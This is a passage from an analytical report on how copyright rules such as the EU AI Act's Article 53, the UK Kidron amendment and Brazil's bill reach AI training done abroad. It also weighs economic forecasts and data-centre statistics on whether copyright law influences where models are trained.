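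Article 53 covers only general-purpose models. A company that trains a specialised model abroad has no obligations under it, while a European competitor that trains the same kind of model at home must respect opt-outs under the copyright directive. Under the guidelines, a model is generally considered general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations, about a third of the usual estimate for GPT-3, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Because this list doesn't include music, a song generator like Suno's may fall outside the rule, although Suno trained on millions of recordings.

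Rättzén also described a way round the rule for general-purpose models. A developer could avoid selling its model in Europe and instead license it to a foreign company, which would build a chatbot on it and sell that in the EU. The Act classes the chatbot as an "AI system", and Article 53 puts no duties on companies that only provide systems. He thought a very broad reading of "provider" might be the only remedy, and the Commission has since adopted one. Under its guidelines, a developer whose model reaches the EU inside another company's product has placed the model on the EU market, unless its licence clearly excludes the EU. If the other company sells there despite the exclusion, the Commission will treat that company as the model's provider, which would make it responsible for training data it did not choose and may know nothing about.

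The guidelines set out how the Commission will apply the Act and do not bind the courts, but this gap now looks small.

The dispute over Recital 106 is harder to resolve. Quintais mainly argues that Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which does not cover copying in Singapore. A company that copies only in Singapore therefore has nothing to comply with, and the recital cannot add an obligation, because recitals explain EU legislation and cannot create duties by themselves. Rättzén thinks the binding text does support the wider reading, because Article 2 applies the Act to providers established anywhere, and Article 53(1)(c) requires all of them to respect opt-outs.

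Meta and Google helped pay for Quintais's brief and would benefit if he is right, but his argument rests on orthodox doctrine and deserves an answer. Its main weakness is that the duty to respect opt-outs would bind only companies that already owe it under the directive, so large models from the United States and China would escape the central part of the provision. EU courts interpret legislation by its purpose and would be reluctant to accept that result. It is much less clear whether they could avoid it without extending EU copyright law beyond the EU's borders.

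Some scholars have looked for a connection with EU territory that would justify a wider reading. One suggestion is to apply the duty only if the provider scraped websites hosted on servers in the EU. If the newspaper's server is in Frankfurt, the company in Singapore would owe the duty. Quintais answers that many websites use content delivery networks, which store copies of each page on servers around the world. A crawler in Singapore may receive the newspaper's article from a server in Singapore. The Court of Justice also held in *Wintersteiger* that courts cannot use a server of uncertain location to determine where a harmful act took place.

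Quintais also rejects treating the foreign copying and the sale in the EU as a single process, because the AI Act, like copyright law, distinguishes training a model from offering it. The Court of Justice is unlikely to settle the matter soon if it follows Szpunar and leaves the training questions in *Like Company* unanswered.

The dispute may matter less for companies that have signed the code. Quintais, writing about the third draft, thought it could mean that signatories would respect opt-outs wherever they crawl, or only within the EU. The final text does not mention the place of training, but it calls for a policy covering every model on the EU market. That is hard to reconcile with an exception for models trained elsewhere, which would exempt nearly all of them.

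Read literally, Article 53(1)(c) requires only a policy, so a company could publish an excellent one and ignore it. Rättzén thought the purposive approach of EU law favours a broader reading, and the code commits signatories to implementing their policies. But under Recital 108, the AI Office should monitor compliance without assessing the training data work by work. If the newspaper complains, the Office can check whether the company's crawler reads robots.txt files, but it is not expected to search the training set for the newspaper's articles.

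Owners also receive nothing when the Office imposes a fine. They can complain to the Office but cannot sue under the Act. Rättzén found it strange that the legislators wanted owners to study training summaries but gave them no claim for what they might find. He suggested that a court might read the Act as making foreign training that ignores opt-outs an infringement of EU copyright. Quintais thinks this confuses two separate laws. He does see an indirect route, since a national court may conclude that a provider whose crawler ignores an opt-out signal recognised by the code also broke the directive's opt-out rule. On his view of territoriality, that helps the newspaper only if the copying took place in the EU.

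Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Rättzén worried that their developers would have to retrain them on smaller datasets. The guidelines remove most of that burden. A provider does not have to retrain an old model if it cannot undo what it did in the past and it discloses and justifies this, in which case the newspaper's articles would stay in the model.

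### The comparison with patents

Patent law once had the same loophole. Suppose a chemist holds a patent, valid only in Germany, on a method of making a vitamin. A rival uses the method in another country and ships the vitamin to Germany. Under the old rule, nobody infringed the patent, because the rival used the method abroad. Many countries now let patent holders stop such imports. When the US Congress considered the change in 1986, a House report said that competitors could accept the limited risks of producing abroad in exchange for lower costs, and that there was no policy reason to encourage them.

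Rättzén proposes a copyright rule of this kind. Anyone who places an AI system or model on a country's market would be liable if its development involved mining works protected there without permission, wherever the mining happened. Each country would add its own exceptions. Unlike Article 53, the rule would cover systems as well as models and let copyright owners bring their own claims.

The comparison with method patents fits in one important respect. A method patent is valuable mainly because of the product, and a model harms authors mainly through what it can do in their home market. In both cases the law would impose liability for an act in the home country.

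The comparison with patents fits less well when a developer tries to work out what it may use. Patent offices publish patents, so a company that wants to import a vitamin can search them. Copyright arises automatically, so a developer has no register that lists the owners of billions of web pages. Countries also agree that using a patented method without permission is wrong, at least where the patent is valid, but they disagree about whether training on copyright works is wrong.

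A right to stop sales would also be disproportionate for models. The vitamin is made by one method, so it makes sense to let the owner of that method block the import. But a model is made from an enormous number of works, and if each owner could have it taken off the market, one photographer could close a service with millions of users. A right to payment would suit models better.

Treaty law is another difficulty. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, lacks the Paris Convention's provision on such imports, and it provides that the law of the country where the owner claims protection governs "exclusively". Rättzén concedes that this might forbid his own proposal unless states amend the treaties. But a German court could read the same words in the proposal's favour, since it would be applying German law to a sale in Germany.

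### Proposals in other places

The British Parliament came close to passing a stricter rule than the EU's. In January 2025 the House of Lords adopted an amendment to a data bill from Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent peer. It would have required operators of crawlers and general-purpose models with links to the UK to comply with British copyright law wherever they did their copying. The government removed it in the House of Commons. Kidron then proposed narrower amendments requiring developers to disclose which works they had used, and the Lords insisted on these several times before giving way in June. In return, the government agreed to publish an economic assessment and a report, which it did in March 2026.

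The British mining exception covers only non-commercial research, so the amendment would have required a licence for nearly every protected work used to train a commercial model on sale in the UK. A developer that had respected every European opt-out would still have broken the rule. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) observe in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI policy, that the UK lacks the EU's power to shape markets. A developer might retrain a model to keep its European customers but is much less likely to do so for British ones.

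Brazil's AI bill comes closest to applying copyright law itself to foreign training. In the late 2024 draft that Rättzén analysed, only bodies such as research institutions, libraries, museums and news organisations may mine works freely, and only for non-commercial purposes. Other developers must pay, and copyright owners may refuse to let their works be used. The bill covers anyone who develops a system intending to place it on the Brazilian market, but the draft leaves unclear whether the duty to pay extends to training abroad. If it does not, a commercial developer could avoid paying by training elsewhere. In June 2026 the president of the Chamber of Deputies postponed the vote until the Chamber and the Senate agreed (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). Payment for journalists and other producers was still under debate in August (Senado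 Notícias, *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo*, 2026).

China can already exclude a model. Its 2023 rules on generative AI services require providers to respect intellectual property when they train. According to the law firm DLA Piper's survey *Can AI training result in copyright infringement?* (2026), the internet regulator can also act against anyone who offers a model in China in breach of Chinese law, including copyright law. The firm thinks copyright owners may be able to sue in China over training abroad, if Chinese copyright protects their works. However, the standard that foreign developers would have to meet is unsettled. China has no express exception for text and data mining, and its courts are still hearing cases such as the streaming company iQIYI's claim that the developer MiniMax trained on its films and programmes.

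DLA Piper reports that in March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution calling existing copyright law insufficient. Parliament wanted EU copyright law to apply to every generative AI system on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it. That would settle the argument over Recital 106 and remove the distinction between models and systems. The resolution is not binding, and only the Commission can propose the legislation.

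| Rule | What triggers it | Duty about training | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(c)** | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market | A policy for respecting opt-outs | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| **Kidron amendment, UK** | A crawler or model with links to the UK | Compliance with British copyright law | Defeated in 2025 |
| **Brazil's bill** | Developing a system for the Brazilian market | Payment to owners, who may refuse; reach abroad unclear | Before the Chamber of Deputies |
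| **China's 2023 rules** | Offering a generative AI service in China | Respect for intellectual property | In force |
| **European Parliament resolution** | Offering a generative AI system in the EU | Compliance with EU copyright law | Not binding |

### Sovereignty and the level playing field

Rättzén objects that rules of this kind intrude on other states. Singapore allows developers to mine works on its own territory regardless of robots.txt. If the EU penalises a company for relying on that permission, it has in effect replaced Singapore's law with its own. He does not think it helps to call the rule AI regulation, because its standard comes from copyright law.

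International law gives the objection limited support. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory, but may apply its law at home to acts abroad. The EU acts at home when it decides which models companies may sell there, and it does not need a foreign court's help. A judgment for damages may need that help, and foreign judges can refuse. In 2001 a Californian court declined to enforce a French order against Yahoo over the sale of Nazi memorabilia. The objection therefore has more force against Brazil's bill, which could make foreign copying an infringement of Brazilian copyright, than against Article 53.

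Training a large model costs so much that developers usually do it once and then sell the model everywhere. Rättzén fears that if many countries follow the EU, developers would face conflicting copyright laws for the same training run. But the laws would mostly add requirements without contradicting one another. A developer selling in the EU and Brazil would have to leave out works whose owners had opted out in Europe and pay for Brazilian ones. It could do both, because neither law requires it to use a work that the other forbids.

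The drawbacks would still be considerable, and some would affect people in countries that chose different rules. If the developer removes the newspaper's archive to satisfy the EU, its customers in Singapore also get a model trained without the archive. Rättzén regards a single model built to the strictest large market's standard as the best case. He also foresees developers withdrawing from strict markets, which he considers worse.

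The EU argues in Recital 106 of the AI Act that if only companies training in Europe had to respect copyright opt-outs, the law would reward them for training elsewhere. Rättzén accepts this reason but notes that it protects competitors, not authors. He also doubts that the EU can tell which foreign standards are lower, since American fair use differs from the European opt-out and may turn out stricter in some cases.

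Even so, companies that train abroad keep a slight advantage. A company that ignores the newspaper's opt-out on servers in Frankfurt risks a fine and claims from every owner whose work it copied. If it does the same in Singapore and then sells in Germany, it risks only action by the AI Office, which will not check its training data work by work. How much it saves by moving depends on how likely the Office is to find out.

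## Cross-country statistics and economic forecasts

If copyright law influences where AI developers work, countries with lenient laws should have more AI activity than similar countries with strict ones. Economists have looked for this pattern in patents, start-ups and research papers. Consultants, often working for clients who want the law changed, have also forecast how much money a country loses by keeping its law strict.

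### Patents and start-ups

The most widely quoted figures come from Christian Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne. (Alexander Peukert, who devised the hypothetical about training in Japan, is a legal scholar.) Christian Peukert's paper *Copyright and the Dynamics of Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares countries' AI sectors by research publications, participation in open-source projects, patent filings and new companies. In an article for CEPA, a think tank, he reported that permissive countries produced 38 per cent more AI patents and 32 per cent more AI ventures a month than restrictive ones.

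Peukert sorted countries into three tiers. Green countries, such as the United States, Japan and the UK, have broad copyright exceptions. Yellow countries, including most of the EU, allow text and data mining with restrictions. Red countries, including most of South America, let people copy only excerpts. He then used linear regression to control for income, population and research spending, so the 38 per cent is the estimated difference between a permissive country and a restrictive one that are similar in those respects.

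Peukert puts the UK in the wrong tier for AI companies. Its exception covers only non-commercial research, so UK law is stricter for companies than the EU law he colours yellow. His tiers resemble those in *Research Exceptions in Comparative Copyright*, where Flynn, Schirru and colleagues (2022) asked whether each country's law allows the copying and sharing that academic, non-commercial mining needs. If Peukert followed their scheme, the UK's colour reflects the law for universities, not for the start-ups he counted. The UK has one of the world's largest AI sectors, so moving it to a stricter tier would probably narrow the gap.

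Thailand's rating depends on the classification used. Michael Palmedo, who worked on the scheme with Flynn, wrote on Infojustice, a website about copyright and access to knowledge, that Thailand is an example of a green country. But the consultancy Oxford Economics compared seven Asia-Pacific economies in 2026 and placed Thailand among those with more uncertain or restrictive conditions for AI training.

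*Copyright, AI training and the economics of innovation*, by Douzenis, summarises that comparison of seven countries, which covers research, infrastructure, readiness and adoption. Singapore has the most flexible copyright law of the seven and performs strongly throughout. Australia has the least flexible law and performs modestly in frontier research, meaning work on the most capable models. Seven countries are far too few to separate the effect of copyright law from the other differences between Singapore and Australia, and Douzenis acknowledges that many factors explain Australia's position. For statistical evidence he relies on Peukert's figures of 38 and 32 per cent, so his article adds little independent support for them. The article does not name a client.

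Countries with permissive laws also tend to be rich. Palmedo reports that 64 per cent of people in high-income countries live under laws that let researchers copy and share works for mining, compared with 4 per cent in upper-middle-income countries and 3 per cent in low-income ones. Peukert controls for income, which removes some of this difference, but he cannot control for differences he did not measure, such as the supply of venture capital or the presence of large technology companies. Causation may also run the other way, since a country with many AI companies has more people lobbying for an exception.

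Peukert (2025) was more cautious in *The economics of copyright and AI*, written for the European Parliament. He called the link a correlation and said it was difficult to separate copyright from other influences. He put the difference at about 0.5 per cent faster growth in research output, patents and new ventures, but did not say over what period. A gap of 38 per cent would take about five and a half years to open if he means half a percentage point a month, and about 65 years if he means half a point a year.

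Neither version of the figure measures where models are trained. The UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economic assessment that accompanied its March report, states that the government knows of no frontier model trained in a British data centre. It adds that Google DeepMind, which is based in Britain, has trained frontier models abroad. A London laboratory can therefore raise the UK's count of AI patents while copying its training material elsewhere.

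### Academic data mining

Universities are a better place to test the effect of copyright because research exceptions apply to them directly. Flynn and colleagues cite work by Christian Handke, Lucie Guibault, Joan-Josep Vallbé and co-authors, who classified the exceptions of 40 countries. They found that data mining papers made up a significantly smaller share of academic publications in countries where scholars needed specific consent from copyright owners. Among those countries, data mining was less common where the rule of law was stronger.

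The second result makes the first more convincing. Countries with strong rule of law are usually rich and have good universities, which should increase data mining. A decrease makes sense if scholars there obey copyright law more carefully or expect owners to enforce it, and is harder to explain by wealth alone.

But these results show how much data mining scholars do, not whether they move it abroad. The papers missing from a strict country may not have been written anywhere.

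Researchers can also test a law's effect by comparing a country with itself before and after a reform. This removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as language or a long history of strong universities. *A Novel Dataset Measuring Change in Copyright Exceptions* (Palmedo, 2022) records how the laws of 26 countries changed. *Measuring Change in Copyright Exceptions for Text and Data Mining*, by Palmedo, Alvarenga and colleagues, describes a later project that traced mining exceptions across the members of the World Intellectual Property Organization. The project covered 22 years, and Vallbé's tests on the data linked stronger exceptions to more mining research, according to *Empirical Research* (2023) by PIJIP, the American University programme behind the project.

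A before-and-after comparison needs large reforms, and the data contain few of them. Palmedo and colleagues found that high-income countries became only slightly more permissive over two decades, and that former British colonies with a fair-dealing tradition became less permissive on average. The United States, which has the largest AI companies, heavily influences comparisons between countries but contributes almost nothing to comparisons over time, because American fair use is much older than modern AI.

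Estimates also vary with what researchers count. The UK Government cites an earlier study by Palmedo in which technology and hardware companies spent 5.25 per cent more on research and development in countries with fair use than in countries with more restrictive laws. That difference is much smaller than Peukert's 38 per cent for AI patents, and neither figure measures how much a country would gain by changing its law.

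### What an exception might be worth to Britain

*Estimating the impact on investment of a commercial TDM exception* (2025), by the consultancy Europe Economics, calculates that the UK would receive £0.8 billion to £1.8 billion less AI investment in 2025 without a commercial exception for text and data mining (TDM) than with one. The figure excludes smaller losses in science, law, finance and pharmaceuticals. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body whose members largely support a mining exception, commissioned the study.

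Europe Economics estimates that $4.3 billion of UK AI investment in 2025 is sensitive to copyright, compared with $3.2 billion in 2024. For 2025, it starts with expected worldwide AI investment of $320 billion and takes the UK's usual 2 per cent share, or $6.4 billion. It then multiplies this by 67.5 per cent, which is the average share of tasks behind AI investment that survey respondents thought relied on public data that copyright might protect. The polling firm JL Partners conducted the survey for CCIA, questioning 500 developers, investors and others in the British AI industry.

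Europe Economics expects the UK to receive the full $4.3 billion with an exception. Without one, it expects sensitive investment either to stay at $3.2 billion while the rest of the world grows, or to fall by 40 per cent to $1.9 billion. The 40 per cent also comes from the survey, in which respondents expected about 60 per cent of tasks to stay in the UK if the law offered no protection for mining. By these estimates, an exception would add $1.1 billion to $2.4 billion (£0.8 billion to £1.8 billion) of investment.

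The result depends mostly on the assumption that investment stops growing under a law that has not changed. Britain had no commercial mining exception in 2024 either, yet Europe Economics assumes that it still attracted its usual 2 per cent of global investment that year. Europe Economics suggests that companies may have invested because they expected an exception, and would lose confidence if the government refused one. This is plausible, but the survey recorded the expectations of people in the industry, many of whom would benefit from an exception. The government's decision in March 2026 was also less final than the refusal Europe Economics had in mind, because ministers dropped their preferred option without ruling out reform.

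The 67.5 per cent figure is also doubtful, because some of the tasks that respondents counted as dependent on public data may involve no copying in Britain. A London company that builds a legal assistant on an American model, for example, relies on mined public data, but the mining happened in America and British copyright law did not prevent it. In the same survey, 94 per cent of respondents said their work relied on models built with data-mining techniques.

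The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest of the calculation the same. The 20 per cent figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how much British AI investment depends on copying works in Britain.

| Share of investment sensitive to copyright | What happens to it without an exception | Loss in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **67.5% (original)** | No growth, or a 40% fall | £0.8bn to £1.8bn |
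| **20%** | No growth, or a 40% fall | About £0.25bn to £0.5bn |
| **67.5%** | Grows at half the world rate | About £0.4bn |
| **67.5%** | Keeps pace with the world | None |

Europe Economics checked its forecast against two studies of venture capital in cloud computing, which are better evidence in one respect because they examined investment after actual court rulings. One, by the Analysis Group, estimated that a favourable American ruling in 2008 had added between $728 million and $1.3 billion in venture capital over two and a half years. That is equivalent to $35 million to $62 million a year in an economy the size of Britain's. Europe Economics multiplied this by 8.2 to allow for growth since 2011, then by 5 on the assumption that venture capital makes up a fifth of total investment. This gave $1.4 billion to $2.5 billion, close to its forecast.

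Without the final multiplication, the result would be about $0.3 billion to $0.5 billion. The other study, by CCIA itself, concerned restrictive rulings in France and Germany. The same method gave $575 million, about half the low end of the forecast range. Europe Economics concludes only that its estimate is probably of the right order of magnitude.

### What opt-outs might cost the EU

The largest figures come from *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a Lisbon Council brief funded by Meta. It compares the EU's current opt-out with an opt-in regime, in which developers need a licence for every work, and an unrestricted copyright exception, in which owners cannot object.

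In his central scenario, an unrestricted exception would add €1.2 trillion to the EU's gross domestic product (GDP) by 2035 compared with opt-in, and opt-out would add €942 billion, or 79 per cent of that. The €258 billion difference is his estimate of the GDP lost by letting owners refuse.

These numbers depend on how much opt-in would slow AI in Europe. Biga argues that if every work needs permission, so many owners can refuse that nobody can assemble a useful collection, a problem economists call the tragedy of the anticommons. This is a strong argument against trying to train a large model in Europe under an opt-in law, but it is weaker as a forecast for the whole economy, because much of the gain from AI comes from businesses that use it, and European businesses can buy models trained elsewhere.

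If imported models preserved four-fifths of the gain that opt-in would otherwise destroy, and the other figures shrank in proportion, the advantage of opt-out over opt-in would fall from €942 billion to about €188 billion, and the cost of opt-outs from €258 billion to about €52 billion. An EU law that also imposed opt-in on imported models would prevent them from preserving that gain, and the original figures would be easier to defend.

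Biga also warns that strict rules "will trigger the relocation of firms to more permissive jurisdictions". He bases this forecast on the mobility of technology capital, so it is not evidence that companies have moved.

Biga considers opt-out the most balanced of the regimes that respect creators' rights, but Peukert, in a study for the European Parliament, ranks an exception with opt-outs as the worst of his four options. He favours statutory licensing, under which developers could use every work and would pay a rate set by a public authority.

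Peukert's ranking comes from a model of how today's law affects tomorrow's works. AI systems are more valuable when they can draw on a large stock of existing works and a continuing flow of new ones. An unpaid exception lets developers use the whole stock, but creators receive no money and may then produce less. Opt-outs also shrink the stock. Under individually negotiated licences, creators are paid, but negotiating with everyone costs so much that developers deal mainly with large owners, which makes the training data less representative. Under statutory licensing, developers get the whole stock and creators are paid, although Peukert expects consumers to bear most of the cost through higher prices.

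Peukert's crucial assumption is how important new human work is to AI. He cites research in which creators reduced their output after learning that AI had trained on their works, and an experiment in which personalised news recommendations lost their advantage after a day and a half without fresh data. But that experiment used records of readers' clicks, not new creative works, so it is weak evidence of how quickly an AI model needs new novels. If existing works are enough, payments to creators bring less benefit and a free exception looks better. Peukert lists the importance of new data as a gap in the evidence, and the online version of his model lets users change this assumption.

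### What owners might gain or lose

Creators have mostly contributed surveys to the British debate rather than economic forecasts. The UK Government cites the Independent Society of Musicians, which reported that 99 per cent of the creators it surveyed said developers had scraped their work without consent. The Government also cites a survey by a collecting society for artists, in which only 22 per cent had identified such a use and 63 per cent were unsure. Since developers rarely disclose which individual works they use, the difference probably reflects respondents' suspicions more than their knowledge.

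The same assessment allows a rough comparison with the industry's figures. Microsoft reportedly pays authors $2,500 for each HarperCollins book it uses in training. At that price, authors would receive $1.25 billion for 500,000 books, the approximate number in Anthropic's settlement. That is slightly more than the lower end of Europe Economics' estimated gap in British investment.

The two sums aren't directly comparable. The books would come from authors around the world and the payment might be made only once, while the investment figure covers one country for one year. A developer might also negotiate a lower price for so many books, or use fewer of them. The calculation still shows that including or excluding payments to owners can matter as much to an estimate as how it treats relocation. Europe Economics counts only investment, so its estimate leaves out the income a British novelist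 loses when a developer doesn't pay.

Actual licensing income is still small. Peukert put the known deals between AI developers and content providers at $300 million or more by September 2025. According to the UK Government, worldwide sales of training datasets came to about 1 per cent of global AI investment. This suggests that data is cheap compared with chips and staff, but the share is low partly because developers have used so much material without paying.

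### The British government's assessment

The government's assessment gives no monetary value for any of the four options in its consultation and does not identify a preferred one. It examines the effects each would have under two scenarios. In one, developers continue to train on online works in permissive countries and copyright owners can do little to stop them. In the other, court rulings, new laws or better blocking tools lead developers to buy more licences.

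In the first future, a broad British exception would make little difference to large developers, who can already train abroad, or to owners, who earn little from online works. In the second, it would affect both much more. By joining the lenient countries, Britain could attract training, but owners would lose licence fees that developers were paying elsewhere.

An exception with an opt-out would have an effect between those of a broad exception and the present law, depending on how many owners opted out. Requiring licences for all training, including that of imported models, could bring owners the most income or very little, depending on whether developers paid or withdrew.

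The assessment is most useful for its evidence on what influences companies' decisions. About one in three British AI start-ups were reportedly considering a move abroad. More than 25 per cent cited better funding and access to a larger market, while just over 10 per cent cited the regulatory environment, which covers far more than copyright. About 1 per cent of businesses said that copyright risk was preventing or delaying their use of AI. The government thinks copyright, computing power and energy costs may all have contributed to the decline in notable British models.

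These figures concern different decisions, and none applies directly to a company choosing where to train a frontier model. A start-up with twenty employees may move for funding, and an accountancy firm may have no interest in training models at all. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a survey of thousands of businesses is weak evidence of how those few would respond.

### Training location, use and licensing

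In November 2025 the trade body CCIA advised the government on how to carry out its assessment. CCIA's *AI and Copyright* argues that a mining exception would affect whether companies train models in the UK more than whether people there can use them. CCIA also expects little effect on licensing, because without an exception developers will train in countries that don't require licences. Owners of works that developers cannot freely copy could still sell access, and CCIA says most deals already concern what users see in a model's answers.

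If this is right, an exception would benefit only training, other data mining and the work that develops around them, such as fine-tuning. The government values all frontier model development in Britain at about £2 billion in 2024. It puts the gains from AI use across the economy at £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030, though it calls this estimate highly uncertain. By CCIA's own reasoning, supporters of an exception cannot count the larger sum as a benefit of it, since British businesses would use AI either way.

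The argument also undermines the forecast that CCIA commissioned. Europe Economics treats 67.5 per cent of AI investment as sensitive to the law because the work it funds relies on public data. But if companies can train abroad and sell in Britain, investment in products built on foreign-trained models should be much less sensitive. The 20 per cent in the table may be too low, but it fits CCIA's account of the industry better.

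This implies that refusing an exception earns copyright owners little while developers can copy their works abroad. CCIA concludes that an exception would have "no obvious impacts" on owners. That leaves out owners who license works to smaller British firms for fine-tuning, which is harder to move abroad. These owners would be the most likely to lose fees under an exception.

Copyright owners who accept the rest of CCIA's argument should focus on market-access rules that require licences for training. CCIA opposes these rules because they could keep the best models out of Britain, which has much more to lose from that than from losing training. If companies withheld models and Britain lost only 4 per cent of the lowest estimate of gains from AI use, the cost would be about £2.2 billion a year, more than the current value of frontier model development there. However, the government notes that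 the EU's transparency rules have not caused leading developers to withdraw their models.

Even with such a rule, owners would earn nothing from a developer that excluded their works or left the British market. CCIA calls the effect on licensing ambiguous. An owner whose work is hard to replace, such as the publisher of a specialist medical database, would have more bargaining power than a photographer with ordinary pictures of London.

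All of this assumes that training remains cheap and lawful somewhere else. CCIA bases that assumption on American fair use, which it calls well established, although American courts have not settled whether fair use covers training. If they required licences, a British exception could attract training to Britain, as its supporters hope, but British copyright owners would then have real licence income to lose.

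## Where models have been trained, and what moved them

Forecasts of where companies would train large models can now be compared with where they did. Most of the computing power behind those models is in the United States, where the law on training is unsettled, and very little is in Japan, even though Japan has had one of the world's most permissive copyright laws since 2019.

### Counts by country

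Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centres from satellite pictures and building permits, listed 99 large AI data centres in late November 2026. The five largest are all American. The biggest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has computers that can draw 1,246 megawatts, and Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, is second, at 1,037. In a slightly older version, Epoch AI ranked a 473-megawatt data centre in Johor, Malaysia, fifth.

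Europe is far behind in AI computing power. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe appear to have less combined computing power than New Carlisle alone. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at about 5 per cent and China's at about 11 per cent.

These lists are incomplete. Epoch AI estimates in its *Methodology* that its list covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true figure could be from 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the listed sites are American, even though Epoch AI includes smaller sites abroad. The list may somewhat exaggerate the American lead, but missing sites would have to be very large and very well hidden to reverse it.

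The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), gives counts of notable models, which Epoch AI selects for technical advances, historical importance or frequent citation. The table shows these counts beside the law on commercial training. "Not shown" means Stanford HAI's charts, which cover selected countries, do not include the country.

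| Country | May a company train on copyright works without a licence? | Notable models, 2025 | Data centres of all kinds, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Depends on fair use; unsettled | 50 | 5,427 |
| **China** | No express exception; unsettled | 30 | 449 |
| **South Korea** | Fair-use defence; policy undecided | 5 | Not shown |
| **UK** | No | 1 | 523 |
| **France** | Yes, unless the owner opts out | 1 | 322 |
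| **Germany** | Yes, unless the owner opts out | Not shown | 529 |
| **Japan** | Yes, with limits | Not shown | 222 |
| **Singapore** | Yes, with lawful access | Not shown | Not shown |

The last column counts all data centres equally regardless of size, including ordinary ones that host websites and company records. Germany has more data centres than China, but it is not thought to have more AI computing power.

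The model counts are also an unreliable guide to growth. Stanford HAI found that releases fell in every major region in 2025, but The Next Web (2026) reported that China's total had doubled from 15 to 30 in a year. Fudan University quotes the same earlier figure of 15 Chinese models for 2024, alongside 40 American ones. Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database. The total for 2024 has therefore risen since Stanford HAI first published it, and only figures from the same edition can show a trend.

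### One model, three countries

Suppose a company based in Paris copies a million books on to a server in Dublin, then trains a model on them in Iowa. Stanford HAI would count the model as French, because it classifies models by the institutions where their authors work. A list of data centres would show the site in Iowa. Neither would record the first copies, which were made in Dublin and would be subject to Irish copyright law.

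Google DeepMind shows how far apart these places can be. Ritchie and colleagues recount that it was founded in London in 2010 and has belonged to Google, a Californian company, since 2014. It has trained frontier models outside Britain. If a model has authors in London and California, Stanford HAI can count it once for each country. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* splits such a model's training computation equally between the countries, and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of the total. That result reflects who developed the models, because Poleg had no data on where the chips were.

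Data centres are also poor evidence of who trained which model. Companies rent computing power from each other, often under secret agreements, and use the same chips to train models and to answer customers' questions. Some training runs use more than one site: according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Google reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 across several, and OpenAI reportedly did the same with GPT-4.5. Developers themselves are publishing less. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the datasets behind several of their largest models.

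The record can therefore show where large-scale training was possible and who could do it, but not where a developer copied a particular newspaper, which is what copyright liability depends on.

### Before and after the new exceptions

If permissive copyright law attracts training, a country that relaxes its law should see training increase relative to similar countries that do not. Japan's broad exception took effect in 2019. Singapore's followed in 2021, the year by which EU member states had to write the opt-out rule into national law. The UK has not changed its rules since 2014, so it is a useful comparison.

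*Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers 500 machines from 2019 to March 2025. The American share of their total performance rose from about 70 per cent to about 75 per cent over that period. Japan, Germany and the UK, which had been prominent in public supercomputing, lost ground. Japan had its copyright exception for the whole period, Germany had one for the second half, and the UK never had one for companies. In May 2025 Epoch AI judged that Japan, Germany and France played only marginal roles.

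The likely reason is a change in who owned this computing power. Governments and universities owned most of it in 2019, but companies owned about 80 per cent by 2025. Most of those companies were American, partly because Amazon, Microsoft and Google already had 68 per cent of the cloud computing market in 2019. Countries whose computing power was mainly public fell behind, whatever their copyright law allowed.

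South Korea does not fit the copyright explanation well. It has no settled policy on training, yet it produced five notable models in 2025. Japan, by contrast, does not appear in Stanford HAI's chart, which includes places with only one notable model.

Singapore is too small for a fair comparison of totals, but the big site in Johor offers some evidence about what draws companies to a location. Johor is across a narrow strait from Singapore, and Singapore's copyright exception does not apply there. A company that chose the region for its copyright law would want its servers in Singapore. But Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022, largely because of the electricity they use, and much of the building went to Johor instead.

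This test can rule out a massive shift of computing power to Japan, but it could easily miss a modest gain. If Japan's exception raised its share of the world's AI computing power from 2 to 2.5 per cent, the country would have a quarter more than before, which its government could fairly call a success. But the data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, and adding a single large machine can change a small country's share by more than half a percentage point.

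In 2019 hardly any developer worried about being sued over training data. The years since late 2022, when the first American lawsuits over generative AI came, are a better test of the copyright explanation. In those years copyright owners brought more than 70 cases in the United States, and American law became much riskier for developers, while Japanese and Singaporean law remained comparatively safe. If copyright risk determined where companies train models, new training sites should have started to appear outside the United States. Instead, companies put the five largest in Tennessee, Indiana, Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

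Developers may have expected to win in court, and two of the first three judges to rule on fair use did accept it for training. If developers did expect to win, American law was attractive all along, and the growth of American data centres fits the copyright explanation. But that growth fits the other explanations at least as well, so it does not help to choose between them.

### Electricity, chips, money and staff

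American copyright law is federal, so it cannot explain why Epoch AI lists 15 sites in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. Epoch AI notes that many of the new sites are close to major power infrastructure and fibre-optic networks.

Electricity has become harder to find as the machines have grown. The most powerful AI supercomputer of 2019 needed 13 megawatts, and by March 2025 the leading one needed about 300. Colossus 2 now draws four times that. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* mainly finds that the time it takes to get power matters most in choosing a site, while energy prices and tax incentives are secondary. This finding comes from a model of investors' returns, and companies may not decide exactly as the model assumes, but it fits the pattern of sites in the United States well.

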